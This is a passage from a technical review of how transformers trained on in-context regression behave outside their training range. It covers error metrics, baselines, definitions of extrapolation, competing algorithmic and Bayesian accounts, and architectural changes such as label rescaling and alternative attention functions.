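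| σ | MSE, transformer | MSE, clipped regression | NMSE, transformer | NMSE, clipped regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 3.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 9.8 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 24.48 | 19.7 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 26.0 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The close match in MSE at σ = 10 is partly luck. The transformer's MSE is 24% above the baseline at σ = 9 but only 4% above it at σ = 10. Dividing the published MSE by the published NMSE gives an average squared function value of about 40 at σ = 9 and 42 at σ = 10, whereas the formula 4σ²/9 gives 36 and 44. The functions sampled for the σ = 9 test were therefore probably larger than average, and those for the σ = 10 test smaller. NMSE is less sensitive to this chance variation, and it puts the transformer about 30% worse than clipped regression at σ = 3 and about 11%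 worse at σ = 10.

At large σ, the error curve is therefore a poor measure of how well the model fits the line before any limit on its output takes effect.

A model that always predicts 22% of the true value matches the measured MSE at σ = 10 as well as clipped regression does. But when the true value is 1, clipped regression predicts 1, while this model predicts 0.22.

Two models can have similar error curves without sharing a ceiling at ±2, which is another reason not to infer clipping from average errors. Naim and colleagues retrained a model without final normalisation. At σ = 2 its error was 0.025, well below 0.042, the lowest average error possible for a predictor limited to ±2, so some of its predictions were almost certainly outside that range. Yet at σ = 10 its error was higher than the standard model's.

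Naim and colleagues also tested the effect of scale alone. They took prompts from the training distribution, multiplied all the labels, including the correct answer, by a factor α, and divided the average size of the new predictions by α times the average size of the original ones. This ratio is 1 for least squares at every α, but it fell well below 1 for the transformer, with or without final normalisation. It would also fall below 1 for clipped regression, to about 0.32 at α = 10. A low ratio therefore shows that predictions don't scale in proportion to the labels, but it doesn't distinguish clipping from other causes of predictions that are too small. Plotting predictions against true values for the same prompts would distinguish them.

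### Comparison with nearest neighbours and kernels

How bad a transformer's error looks depends on the method it is compared with. Least squares has no error on noiseless lines, so any error is infinitely larger in relative terms. Almost any method beats always predicting zero, and simple methods that use only nearby examples fall between these two in how hard they are to beat.

In the 2024 paper by Naim and colleagues, the three-nearest-neighbour rule had an error of 4.0 at σ = 10, compared with 73.5 for the transformer. At every σ, the rule's error was between about 1% and 2% of the error from always predicting zero.

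The later paper adds kernel methods, which weight the context examples by their similarity to the query. Nadaraya–Watson regression predicts a weighted average of the labels. Kernel ridge regression fits a combination of similarity functions to the examples, with a small penalty on large coefficients. The table shows the MSE for straight lines.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
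|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.23 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

Inside the training range, the transformer has a lower error than all three kernel methods. By σ = 10, its error has grown by a factor of three million, while theirs have grown by a factor of about 100, as 4σ²/9 predicts for a scale-equivariant method. For a fixed set of inputs, each kernel method multiplies the labels by weights that don't depend on the labels, so multiplying the labels by ten multiplies the prediction by ten.

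Naim and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the transformer isn't running one of these kernel methods, and it is good evidence for that. It doesn't show that nearest neighbours extrapolate better in general, because a coefficient shift leaves the query within the range of the context inputs. If the query moves to x = 2.8 while the context stays between −1 and 1, the nearest-neighbour rule also levels off, predicting roughly the value at the edge of the context whatever the slope.

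The baseline's advantage also disappears in the 20-dimensional tests of Garg and colleagues, where the context contains no close neighbours. The same baseline can therefore make a transformer look poor in one dimension and impressive in twenty.

### Training ranges without an edge

A normal distribution has no largest value, so the edge of the training range depends on a convention. One option is to use the largest value that occurred in training. For the 2024 models of Naim and colleagues, that is about 6 for inputs and about 20 for function values, which reach further because ax + b includes the product of two normally distributed numbers.

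By this convention, the 12-layer model's boundary values of about ±13.7 are not at the edge. A training value is larger than that with a probability of about 4 in 10 million, so a full run contains roughly 500 such values. That is probably too few to affect the training loss noticeably, but their presence is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's suggestion that models memorise the largest and smallest training values.

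When training inputs and coefficients are drawn from a uniform distribution, they are equally common right up to their limits, but function values become rarer near theirs. If the slope, intercept and input all lie between −1 and 1, the function value is near 2 only when all three are close to their limits. Only about one function value in 12,000 is larger than 1.9 in absolute value.

Defining the training range by a fixed probability instead of an observed maximum works for both distributions. If a value counts as outside when fewer than one in a million training examples exceed it in size, the limit for standard normal training is about 4.9 for an input and about 13 for a function value. Unlike the observed maximum, these limits don't change as training continues.

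### One input or twenty

Doubling the inputs is a more severe shift in 20 dimensions than in one because, in many dimensions, nearly all the inputs lie in a thin shell. A standard normal vector of d numbers has a typical length close to √d, and the spread around that length stays at about 0.7 however large d becomes.

| Numbers in each input | Typical length | Share of training inputs at least twice as long |
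|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 22 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1 in 800 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 in 250 million |

Image generators have the same geometry. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it to define the region that training covers as a set of shells around the training images, and finds that generation leaves this region early.

The size of a shift also depends on how many inputs it changes, because the transformer receives a whole prompt. Doubling one scalar query is a minor change, but doubling all 41 scalar inputs in a prompt is a major one, because 41 normal numbers together form a vector in 41 dimensions. Fewer than one training prompt in 10¹⁴ would be as large overall as the doubled prompt. An input shift of 2 and a query shift of 2 are therefore very different tests, even for straight lines with one input.

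An input's rarity in training doesn't by itself predict failure. Garg and colleagues' model predicted well when a 20-dimensional query was doubled in length, although a training run contains only a handful of inputs that long.

### Inside or outside the convex hull

A stricter definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing a set of points. For numbers on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used the same definition earlier.

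In high dimensions, almost every new point is outside. For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi puts the threshold at about

$$N=\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

training points. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull if N is above this threshold, and outside if N is below it. For d = 100, the formula gives 11 trillion. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images after a trained network had converted each image into 512 numbers. Using 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images from the ImageNet collection lay inside the hull of the training images. Using 30, only 1% did. Since such networks are accurate anyway, they conclude that membership of the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

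For in-context regression, whether a query counts as extrapolation depends on which points form the hull. If the hull is formed by 40 context inputs, a single normally distributed query lies outside it about 5% of the time. Doubling the width of the query distribution raises this to about 29%, so most queries in such a test still lie between context examples.

With 20-dimensional inputs, nearly every query lies outside the convex hull of the examples in its prompt. Balestriero and colleagues quote a formula for normally distributed data, which implies that even the origin, the most central query, has a 50% chance of lying outside the hull of 40 examples. A typical query is about 4.5 away from the origin and much more likely to be outside. If every query outside the hull counts as extrapolation, the model of Garg and colleagues extrapolated successfully on almost every ordinary prompt.

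If each point is instead a whole prompt, the inputs alone take up 800 dimensions, and 32 million training prompts are far too few to surround a new one. Every test would then count as extrapolation, even those with no shift.

Whether an input counts as extrapolation also depends on how the data are represented. A model that fits quadratics could represent each input as the pair (x, x²). These pairs lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola lies inside the convex hull of other points on it. The input 0.5 would therefore count as extrapolation even if training included 0.4 and 0.6.

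Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, bases his criticism on this dependence. He studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, whose last hidden layer contains 128 numbers. Compressing these to 8 numbers, or even 4, left the accuracy unchanged. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. He also found that an image's distance to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside the hull.

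Li and colleagues' results also support checking how well the training data cover a test. They ran more than 700 tests on materials with a chemical element or crystal structure missing from the training data. Most of the tests were easy because the test materials lay in regions that other training materials covered well. On the few hard tests, where most of the materials lay outside those regions, more training data or longer training improved the predictions little and sometimes made them worse.

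For straight lines, the coefficients and the query give a better definition of "outside the training range" than the raw prompt does. The experimenter knows the exact training ranges of the coefficients and the query, and the definition doesn't change with prompt length.

### How many models?

Most of the published curves describe a single trained model. In the polynomial experiments of Naim and colleagues, the error bars come from testing one model on five sets of 100 functions. For straight lines at σ = 10, the standard deviation between the sets is 2.3, or about 8% of the error. The random choice of functions could explain nearly all of this, since the average squared value of 100 random lines varies by about 7% from set to set. The error bars therefore don't measure how much a second training run would change the curve.

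Garg and colleagues did train three models for each setting, which agreed closely on ordinary prompts but not on scaled inputs.

Other tasks show how large such differences can be:

- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six random seeds. The word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings from the training collection and by 8.57 points on a different collection.
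- *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing the initial weights or the order of the data left accuracy on familiar data the same, but could change accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90%.
- *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained transformers to add long numbers. Some runs reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit additions, but the results varied greatly between seeds.

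*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) altered a few context inputs so that a transformer trained on in-context linear regression would predict a chosen wrong value. With 3 or 6 layers, the altered prompts usually also misled a second model trained from a different seed. This worked less and less well as the models got larger, which suggests that two large models with the same training data may use different methods, though the paper adds that they could be using the same method in different forms.

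Small differences between designs are therefore hard to interpret. For example, the errors of 27, 28 and 30 at σ = 10 among the attention variants of Naim and colleagues could easily change order if the models were retrained. The much larger gap between these models and kernel regression is unlikely to depend on the seed.

### What a clean test would report

A controlled test would start from a fixed set of prompts from the training distribution and change one thing at a time. One series would scale only the labels, a second would scale all the inputs, and a third would move only the query. Naim and colleagues do part of this in their ten-dimensional experiments by reusing the same functions and base inputs at every scale. This avoids the sampling noise that probably distorted the straight-line results at σ = 9 and σ = 10.

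Each point on the error curve would cover one narrow band of sizes, such as functions whose larger coefficient is between 4 and 5, instead of everything up to 5. The report would give the scale factor alongside how often training produced inputs, function values and whole prompts of that size. It would also include MSE, NMSE and the correlation between predictions and true values.

Plots of predictions against true values would show whether a model clips its predictions, shrinks them or stops following the function. The baselines would include least squares, always predicting zero, nearest neighbours and regression clipped at the training limits, since each rules out a different explanation.

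Finally, each of several independently trained models would have its own curve. Naim and colleagues report an average training time of four hours on a single graphics card, so ten runs of one design would take less than two days.

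## Does failure outside the range show that the model has not learned regression?

Failure outside the training range shows that a model does not compute least squares for every prompt. It doesn't show what the model computes inside the range, where its predictions are almost exact. Researchers have proposed several explanations for those predictions.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* argue that a transformer can fit a function to the context examples in a single pass through its layers, using gradient descent or a form of least squares. Both present evidence that trained transformers behave as if they do this. Naim and colleagues reject this account for standard transformers, because least squares would stay exact on the prompts where their models fail. On a third view, the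 model approximates the best prediction under its training distribution. This can look like regression on ordinary prompts, but it does not determine the model's predictions on prompts that training could not produce.

### Gradient descent in one attention layer

The algorithmic account starts from the fact that attention can do the necessary arithmetic. Suppose the labels follow y = w·x for an unknown weight vector w. Gradient descent starts with the guess w = 0 and reduces the squared error

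$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2.$$

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of size η therefore gives the weights (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a query x is

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

As in the one-dimensional case, a linear attention layer can compute exactly this sum. If each position holds an input and its label, the attention score between the query and example i can be xᵢ·x, and the value can be yᵢ. The layer multiplies each score by its value and adds up the products, and its output weights scale the sum by η/n.

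Training finds this solution in the simplest case. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* trained a single linear attention layer on functions of ten inputs, with ten examples per prompt. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. The researchers then averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting a difference in scale, and the loss stayed the same. The evidence for this model therefore includes matching weights as well as similar predictions.

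Standard transformers, with softmax attention and LayerNorm, agreed less closely with gradient descent, and the researchers found this agreement only after making small changes to the architecture. Even a five-layer transformer with linear attention did better than five steps of ordinary gradient descent. To match it, the researchers needed a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step, with ten tuned constants.

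A single step of gradient descent is also far too inaccurate to explain the 12-layer model of Garg and colleagues, who used the average of yᵢxᵢ as one of their baselines. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a short calculation shows that even the best step size leaves 34% of the error from always predicting zero, while the transformer left 0.06%.

Akyürek and colleagues showed that individual layers of a transformer with softmax attention and MLPs can copy, multiply, divide and combine numbers. They built two procedures from these operations, one that performs a gradient step and one that updates a ridge regression to include one more example. Processing 40 examples one at a time would take at least 40 layers. Their best trained model had 16, so it can't be running this particular construction over a full prompt.

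Their evidence about trained models comes mainly from comparing predictions. They used functions of eight inputs and included prompts with too few examples to determine the function, where reasonable methods disagree. The transformer's predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less closely with nearest neighbours, a single gradient step or ridge regression. With shallower models or noisier data, the predictions were closer to those of other methods. They could also recover the fitted weights from the activations in late layers, but this doesn't show that the model uses them. The comparisons used prompts like those in training, so they don't show whether the agreement continues outside the training range.

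### A learned algorithm that fails when the inputs double

Zhang and colleagues provide a case in which we know the algorithm and it still fails. They prove that training a single linear attention layer, from a suitable starting point and with long prompts, leads to the prediction

$$\hat y\approx x\cdot\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i\Big),$$

where Λ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. With a single input centred on zero, Λ is just the average of x². The formula is a gradient step with a separate step size for each direction, and the layer has those step sizes built into its weights.

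Suppose the training inputs have an average square of 1 and the examples come from f(x) = 3x. In a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ is 3, so the layer correctly predicts 3 at x = 1. Doubling every input raises the average square in the context to 4 and the average of yᵢxᵢ to 12, and moves the query to x = 2. The layer now predicts 2 × 12 = 24, but the true value is 6. The prediction is four times too large because the layer still divides by 1, the average square from training, while least squares would divide by 4, the average square in the context.

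This model has learned a regression algorithm and still fails badly under input shift, so such failure alone can't show that a model has no algorithm. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also supports this conclusion, since real gradient descent lost accuracy along with the trained layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their layer's algorithm is not least squares.

Standard transformers don't follow this formula either. With long prompts, the formula gives a normalised error of 64 when all inputs triple, about a thousand times the error of Garg and colleagues' model. That model must therefore adjust at least partly to the size of the inputs in the context.

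Zhang and colleagues found that varying the training inputs does not remove the problem. They drew a new variance for each input coordinate in every prompt, from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A single linear layer still has only one stored value per coordinate. Prompts with large inputs dominate the squared error, so the trained layer divides by 3 instead of 1, and its average prediction is only a third of the true value. GPT-2-style transformers trained on varied inputs did better on large ones, but they were still less accurate than least squares when the variances were nine times as large as in training.

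### Scaling only the labels

Coefficient shift is a sharper test of the algorithmic account because the step size no longer matters. In the formula for one gradient step, every term contains exactly one label, so multiplying all the labels by a constant multiplies the prediction by the same constant, whatever the step size. The same holds for several gradient steps from zero with fixed step sizes, and for ridge regression.

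Naim and colleagues tested this property directly by multiplying all the labels by α. Their ratio r(α) stays at 1 for a scale-equivariant method, but it fell well below 1 for the transformer, with or without the final normalisation. They conclude that the standard model isn't just clipping the output of a correct internal rule.

The result does rule out that these transformers exactly carry out least squares, ridge regression or gradient descent from zero. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* reports an even larger effect with five-dimensional inputs. Scaling the function values by 10 raised a transformer's MSE by a factor of 10⁸, whereas a scale-equivariant method's MSE would rise by a factor of 100.

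However, the comparison with and without the final normalisation is less decisive than it looks. LayerNorm inside the layers limits the effect of large labels in both models, so r(α) must approach zero as α grows, even if a model performs perfect regression on ordinary labels. How early r starts to fall is still informative.

### A method that works only over the training range

Defenders of the algorithmic account can reply that the model runs a fitting procedure that is accurate only for numbers of the size it was trained on. A gradient step multiplies inputs by labels, and a standard transformer has to approximate those products. Training improves the approximation only for the numbers that occur in training.

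*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* gives direct evidence that multiplication is the difficult part. It trained transformers separately on copying numbers, applying a linear map and multiplying. Two layers were enough for an MSE of 10⁻⁸ on copying and linear maps, but eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. The paper also proves that a single softmax attention layer with one head can't square every number exactly. A fitting procedure that relies on approximate multiplication would be slightly inaccurate inside the training range and could make large errors outside it.

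Approximate products may also explain a result that the paper uses against the algorithmic account. If each layer performed one more step of gradient descent, accuracy should keep improving with depth. In the experiments it improved quickly at first, but 64 layers did little better than 32. The MSE levelled off near 10⁻⁸, about a million times higher than gradient descent can reach in the same number format. A model that ran a standard algorithm with imprecise arithmetic could level off in this way.

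Scaling the labels down is a fairer test of the reply, because small labels are common in training. When Garg and colleagues shrank the function's weights to a third, their model's relative error rose from 0.06% to about 1%, so its predictions shrank roughly in proportion, as they should. The model also stayed accurate when the query fell in a different orthant from all the examples, which a method based on nearby examples could not have done.

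Prompts whose labels don't lie on a line provide another check. Any model that is accurate on lines will agree with least squares on them, whatever its method. When the labels come from some other function, least squares still returns the best-fitting line, but a model that only recognises familiar lines would not necessarily do so. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a model trained only on lines by giving it weighted sums of a line and a wave, and its predictions came close to the best-fitting line. This is some of the better evidence that such models do something like regression inside the range.

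The reply is weaker if "range" can mean anything. Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1, and it failed between −1 and 0, although those inputs were no larger in magnitude. A network that had learned to multiply labels only by positive inputs would fail in this way, but so would one that had no fitting procedure at all. If every failure is attributed to leaving the range, no failure can be evidence against the account, and the evidence for it has to come from tests inside the range, like the one with sums of lines and waves.

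### The best prediction under the training distribution

The third account starts from the training objective. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, write out the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. Suppose training uses M linear functions with weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, all equally likely, and adds noise with variance s² to the labels. The best prediction then uses the weighted average

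$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

Training functions that fit the context well get large weights, and the others get weights close to zero. This is Bayesian inference with the training distribution as the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any examples. If the prior is a normal distribution over all coefficient vectors, the same calculation gives ridge regression, and without noise it gives least squares.

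When the weights are normally distributed, the algorithmic and Bayesian accounts lead to the same predictions, so we can't tell from a model's agreement with least squares on ordinary prompts which account is right. Akyürek and colleagues themselves describe their wide, deep models as approaching Bayesian predictors.

Raventós and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by limiting the number of training functions. They used eight inputs, up to 16 noisy examples per prompt and an 8-layer transformer. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the weighted average above, nearly optimal on the training functions and poor on new ones. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, it matched ridge regression on new functions too. Further training on the same functions brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the weighted average would have given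 a lower training loss.

With many training functions, the model predicts as if its prior were the smooth distribution that produced those functions, rather than the finite set it was trained on. The prior still matters, because models trained on weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, learned the best method for that distribution. With noisy labels, that method isn't scale equivariant, so a model can fail the label-scaling test while using a sensible regression method.

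All the new functions in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training functions, so they don't test larger coefficients. For a model trained on noiseless lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, the line 5x + 2 has a prior probability of zero. No training function fits examples from that line, so the best prediction under the training distribution is undefined. Failure on such a prompt is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that the model has learned regression.

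With normally distributed coefficients, the best predictor is exact at any scale, so the account does imply that a model that learned it would stay accurate at large σ. The 2024 models of Naim and colleagues lost accuracy there, so they can only have approximated that predictor.

Perhaps the model treats an unfamiliar line as a noisy version of a familiar one and averages over lines it could have seen. We can check this for the model trained on coefficients between −1 and 1. Any average of training lines is itself a line with coefficients in that range. For test coefficients between −σ and σ, the lowest possible MSE with such a line is

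$$\frac{4(\sigma-1)^3}{9\sigma}.$$

The table compares this calculated minimum with the errors that Naim and colleagues measured.

| σ | Transformer, MSE | Lowest possible MSE using only training lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 32.4 |

The transformer's error is below the minimum at every σ, and at σ = 2 it is about a fifth of the minimum. Just outside the training range, its predictions must follow some lines that are steeper or higher than any it was trained on. This is a small amount of real extrapolation, which averaging over the training functions can't produce.

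### Kernels and stored sequences

Another proposal is that the transformer runs a kernel method, which weights the context examples by their similarity to the query. The gradient step above also has this form, with xᵢ·x as the similarity measure. Under coefficient shift, however, the error of kernel ridge regression at σ = 10 was less than a hundredth of the transformer's, even though Naim and colleagues did not tune its settings on the shifted data.

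However, this comparison provides largely the same evidence as the label-scaling test. The kernel methods, least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and nearest-neighbour averaging are all scale equivariant. A transformer that isn't scale equivariant can't match any of them at every scale, and we can't tell from its errors at σ = 10 which one it resembles inside the range.

Naim and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper that the model works from stored sequences instead. Given only a first input, it retrieves a similar input from training and predicts a value close to its stored label. Once the prompt contains a complete input-label pair, the model retrieves stored mappings that also reproduce that pair, and interpolates if several fit. Each further pair narrows the choice. When the correct value is slightly outside the range of stored values, the closest match is at the edge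 of that range, so the prediction levels off there.

The proposal accounts for the boundary values near the training extremes and the failures on unfamiliar inputs. It also accounts for the benefit of depth if extra layers serve as memory. Naim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully shown that transformers work this way.

One of their arguments against regression is weak. In a last-layer attention head, they saw the weights spread almost evenly over most of the context after about the sixth prediction. They argue that a model using linear regression would not need all those examples, since two points determine a line. But the usual formulas for least squares and gradient descent sum over every example, even when two would be enough, so evenly spread attention is not evidence against either method.

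Whether the transformer could reach its accuracy inside the range by storing training functions depends on the number of input dimensions. A line has only two coefficients, and by a rough calculation, the best match among 94,000 randomly drawn lines would have an MSE of 0.000009, the same as the transformer's. Storing their coefficients would take about 190,000 numbers, or 2% of the number of weights in the standard model, so high accuracy on lines doesn't rule out a lookup table. High accuracy in 20 dimensions does rule one out, because even the best match among all the training functions would be far less accurate than the transformer.

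Raventós and colleagues also tested a more flexible form of storage, in which each training function represents a cloud of similar functions. The transformer did better on new functions, even when they chose the cloud size that gave the best results on those functions.

These results don't rule out Naim and colleagues' proposal, because it lets the model adjust and combine the functions it retrieves. However, a model that smoothly adjusts stored functions until they fit new examples is hard to distinguish from one that runs a regression procedure over a limited range, since both would be accurate on familiar prompts and fail on distant ones. Telling them apart requires looking at what the layers compute, which Naim and colleagues named as their next step.

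## Which changes to the model or its data format improve extrapolation?

The least-squares formula works for labels of any size, whereas a standard transformer learns only from the sizes that occur in training. Training on a wider range extends this limit, but removing the final normalisation or changing the attention rule has mostly left it unchanged. Other changes build part of the answer into the model or its data, from rescaling the numbers in the prompt to supplying a whole fitting formula. The largest gains come from changes that build in much of the answer, though most of the experiments test only coefficient shift.

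### Rescaling the labels

Naim and colleagues tried dividing all the labels in a prompt by a measure of their size, then multiplying the model's prediction by the same number. Suppose the prompt contains (−0.6, −1.0) and (0.4, 4.0), from the line 5x + 2. Dividing the labels by 4 gives −0.25 and 1, which lie on the line 1.25x + 0.5. At x = −0.2, the correct prediction for the scaled line is 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.0, the correct value for the original line.

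This makes the procedure scale equivariant. If all the labels become ten times larger, the model receives the same rescaled prompt, and the final multiplication makes the prediction ten times larger. The prediction can also exceed the limit set by the final normalisation, because the multiplication comes after the readout.

Rescaling reduces accuracy inside the training range. At σ = 1, the error on straight lines rose from 0.000009 to 0.10, more than a fifth of the error from always predicting zero. Naim and colleagues report that rescaling improved predictions far from the training range but worsened them inside it and just beyond it. Since the error of a scale-equivariant method grows in proportion to σ², we can estimate where the benefit begins.

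| σ | Standard model, measured MSE | Rescaled labels, estimated as 0.10σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.10 (measured) |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 10 |

By this estimate, rescaling starts to help between σ = 3 and σ = 4 and removes about 60% of the error at σ = 10.

Part of the loss inside the range may come from the rescaling. The line 0.5x + 0.2 has both coefficients between −1 and 1, but dividing its labels by 0.4 gives 1.25x + 0.5, whose slope is above 1. For a model trained on unscaled labels, even familiar functions would then have slightly different coefficients from those in training.

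Rescaling the labels does not help with unfamiliar inputs. For straight lines, the inputs could be rescaled too, since stretching the x-axis turns one line into another. That might help with an input shift but not with a query shift. If the context inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the query is 2.8, dividing all of them, including the query, by the same number leaves the query just as far outside the context range in relative terms.

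### Nonlinear input and output maps

Naim and colleagues found that replacing the linear embedding and readout with small MLPs made little difference. An MLP could in principle compress large numbers into the training range, but training on small numbers does not teach it to do so. The table shows the NMSE under coefficient shift.

| Degree | Linear maps, σ = 5 | MLPs, σ = 5 | Linear maps, σ = 10 | MLPs, σ = 10 |
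|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The MLPs did slightly worse on lines and somewhat better on degree 6. Each setting has only one trained model, so differences of this size could be due to chance. At σ = 10, even the lowest error in the table is almost half the error of always predicting zero.

### Averaging over the examples

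The set regressor, which has neither attention nor normalisation, averages the outputs of one MLP, φ, over the context pairs and makes its prediction with a second, ρ:

$$r=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi(x_j,y_j),\qquad \hat y=\rho(x,r).$$

Both MLPs have four layers and a width of 256, and the order of the examples can't affect the prediction.

This design suits regression on lines. If φ returned x, y, x² and xy, the four averages would contain everything that least squares needs, and ρ would only have to combine them. But the MLPs have to learn the products and the division from examples with small labels. The error was already more than six times the transformer's at σ = 2, and it rose to 41.9 at σ = 10. A suitable structure did not help here when nothing in training favored a rule that works at every scale.

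### A slower-growing attention function

Attention can fail when a single number in the prompt is very large. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on lines and inputs drawn from normal distributions, then drew only the first input of each test prompt from a wider distribution. The error rose from 0.00006 to 0.05 when that distribution was ten times as wide, and to 2.2 when it was 100 times as wide. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 2. In one prompt from f(x) = x, the first input was 100, and the model predicted −0.28 and 2.15 for the next two inputs, −1.09 and 0.78.

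They attribute this to softmax, which turns a large score into nearly all of the attention weight. Their replacement, Scaled Signed Averaging or SSA, computes the weights as

$$a_i=\frac{g(z_i)}{\sum_k g(z_k)},\qquad g(z)=(1+b|z|)^{\operatorname{sgn}(z)\,n}.$$

Here sgn(z) is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones. A positive score contributes (1 + bz)ⁿ, which grows much more slowly than softmax's eᶻ, and a negative score contributes a number below 1. Each attention head learns its own b and n, which adds only 192 parameters to a model with 12 layers of 8 heads. With b = 1/n, the function approaches softmax as n grows, so training can adjust how selective each head is.

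The next table gives the weights for two positions with scores of 1 and 2, then with both scores multiplied by 10 and by 100. The SSA weights use b = 1 and n = 2.

| Scores | Softmax weights | SSA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.31 and 0.69 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 | 0.22 and 0.78 |
| 100 and 200 | practically 0 and 1 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

Naim and colleagues prove that when all positive scores grow by the same factor, the SSA weights approach fixed proportions, and every position with a positive score keeps some influence. When only one score, z, grows, the other positions still lose their weight, but in proportion to 1/zⁿ instead of exponentially.

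They tested SSA on straight lines under coefficient shift, with normally distributed inputs at the training scale. They report substantially lower errors than with softmax or any of the 13 alternatives they tried, and show the comparison as curves on a logarithmic scale. At σ = 10, the softmax model's error was 45, and the alternatives' errors were between 60 and 104.

The size of the gain is hard to judge because the softmax baseline varies so much between experiments. In the 2024 experiments on straight lines, a 12-layer softmax model had an error of 0.3 at σ = 3, while the SSA paper's baseline, with the same training distribution, had an error of 0.006. The 2024 model's error at σ = 10 was 73.5. The reason for the gain is also unclear, because linear attention avoids softmax's exponential growth too, yet its error at σ = 10 was 79.

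SSA does not appear to reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In a language model with 114 million parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.9 to 19.7. But on straight lines, Naim and colleagues found that SSA still performed poorly when the inputs and the functions were both far from their training distributions. It also leaves the final normalisation in place, so the predictions still have an upper limit.

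### Predicting differences instead of values

People can often continue a simple curve after seeing a few points. Segert and Cohen (2023), in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, built two ideas from cognitive models of such abilities into a 12-layer transformer. They gave it 20 evenly spaced points from a curve and asked for the next ten. The model predicts one value at a time and adds each to its context, so the test begins as a query shift and then extends the context beyond the training range as well. The test curves come from the same three families used in training (lines, sine waves and smooth random curves), all with a little noise.

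The first idea is a "relational bottleneck". The transformer receives only the differences between pairs of function values, together with their positions, and predicts how much the next value will differ from each earlier one. Adding each earlier value to its predicted difference gives 20 estimates of the next value, and the model takes their median. The values 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 have the same differences as 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, so whatever the network learns about low curves also applies to high ones. Adding a constant to every label raises the prediction by exactly that constant. Multiplying the labels by ten changes the differences, so the design isn't scale equivariant. It also turns 20 values into 190 pairs, so attention takes much more computation.

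The second idea is a learned window, which reduces the attention between points that are far apart on the x-axis. For evenly spaced points without noise, a line or a sine wave follows the rule

$$f(i)=c\,f(i-1)-f(i-2),$$

with c = 2 for a line and c = 2 cos(2π/P) for a wave of period P. Once c is known, the two previous values are enough to continue the curve for ever.

Segert and Cohen trained each model three times. The table shows the average squared error over the ten extrapolated points.

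| Model | Lines | Sine waves | Random curves |
|---|---|---|---|
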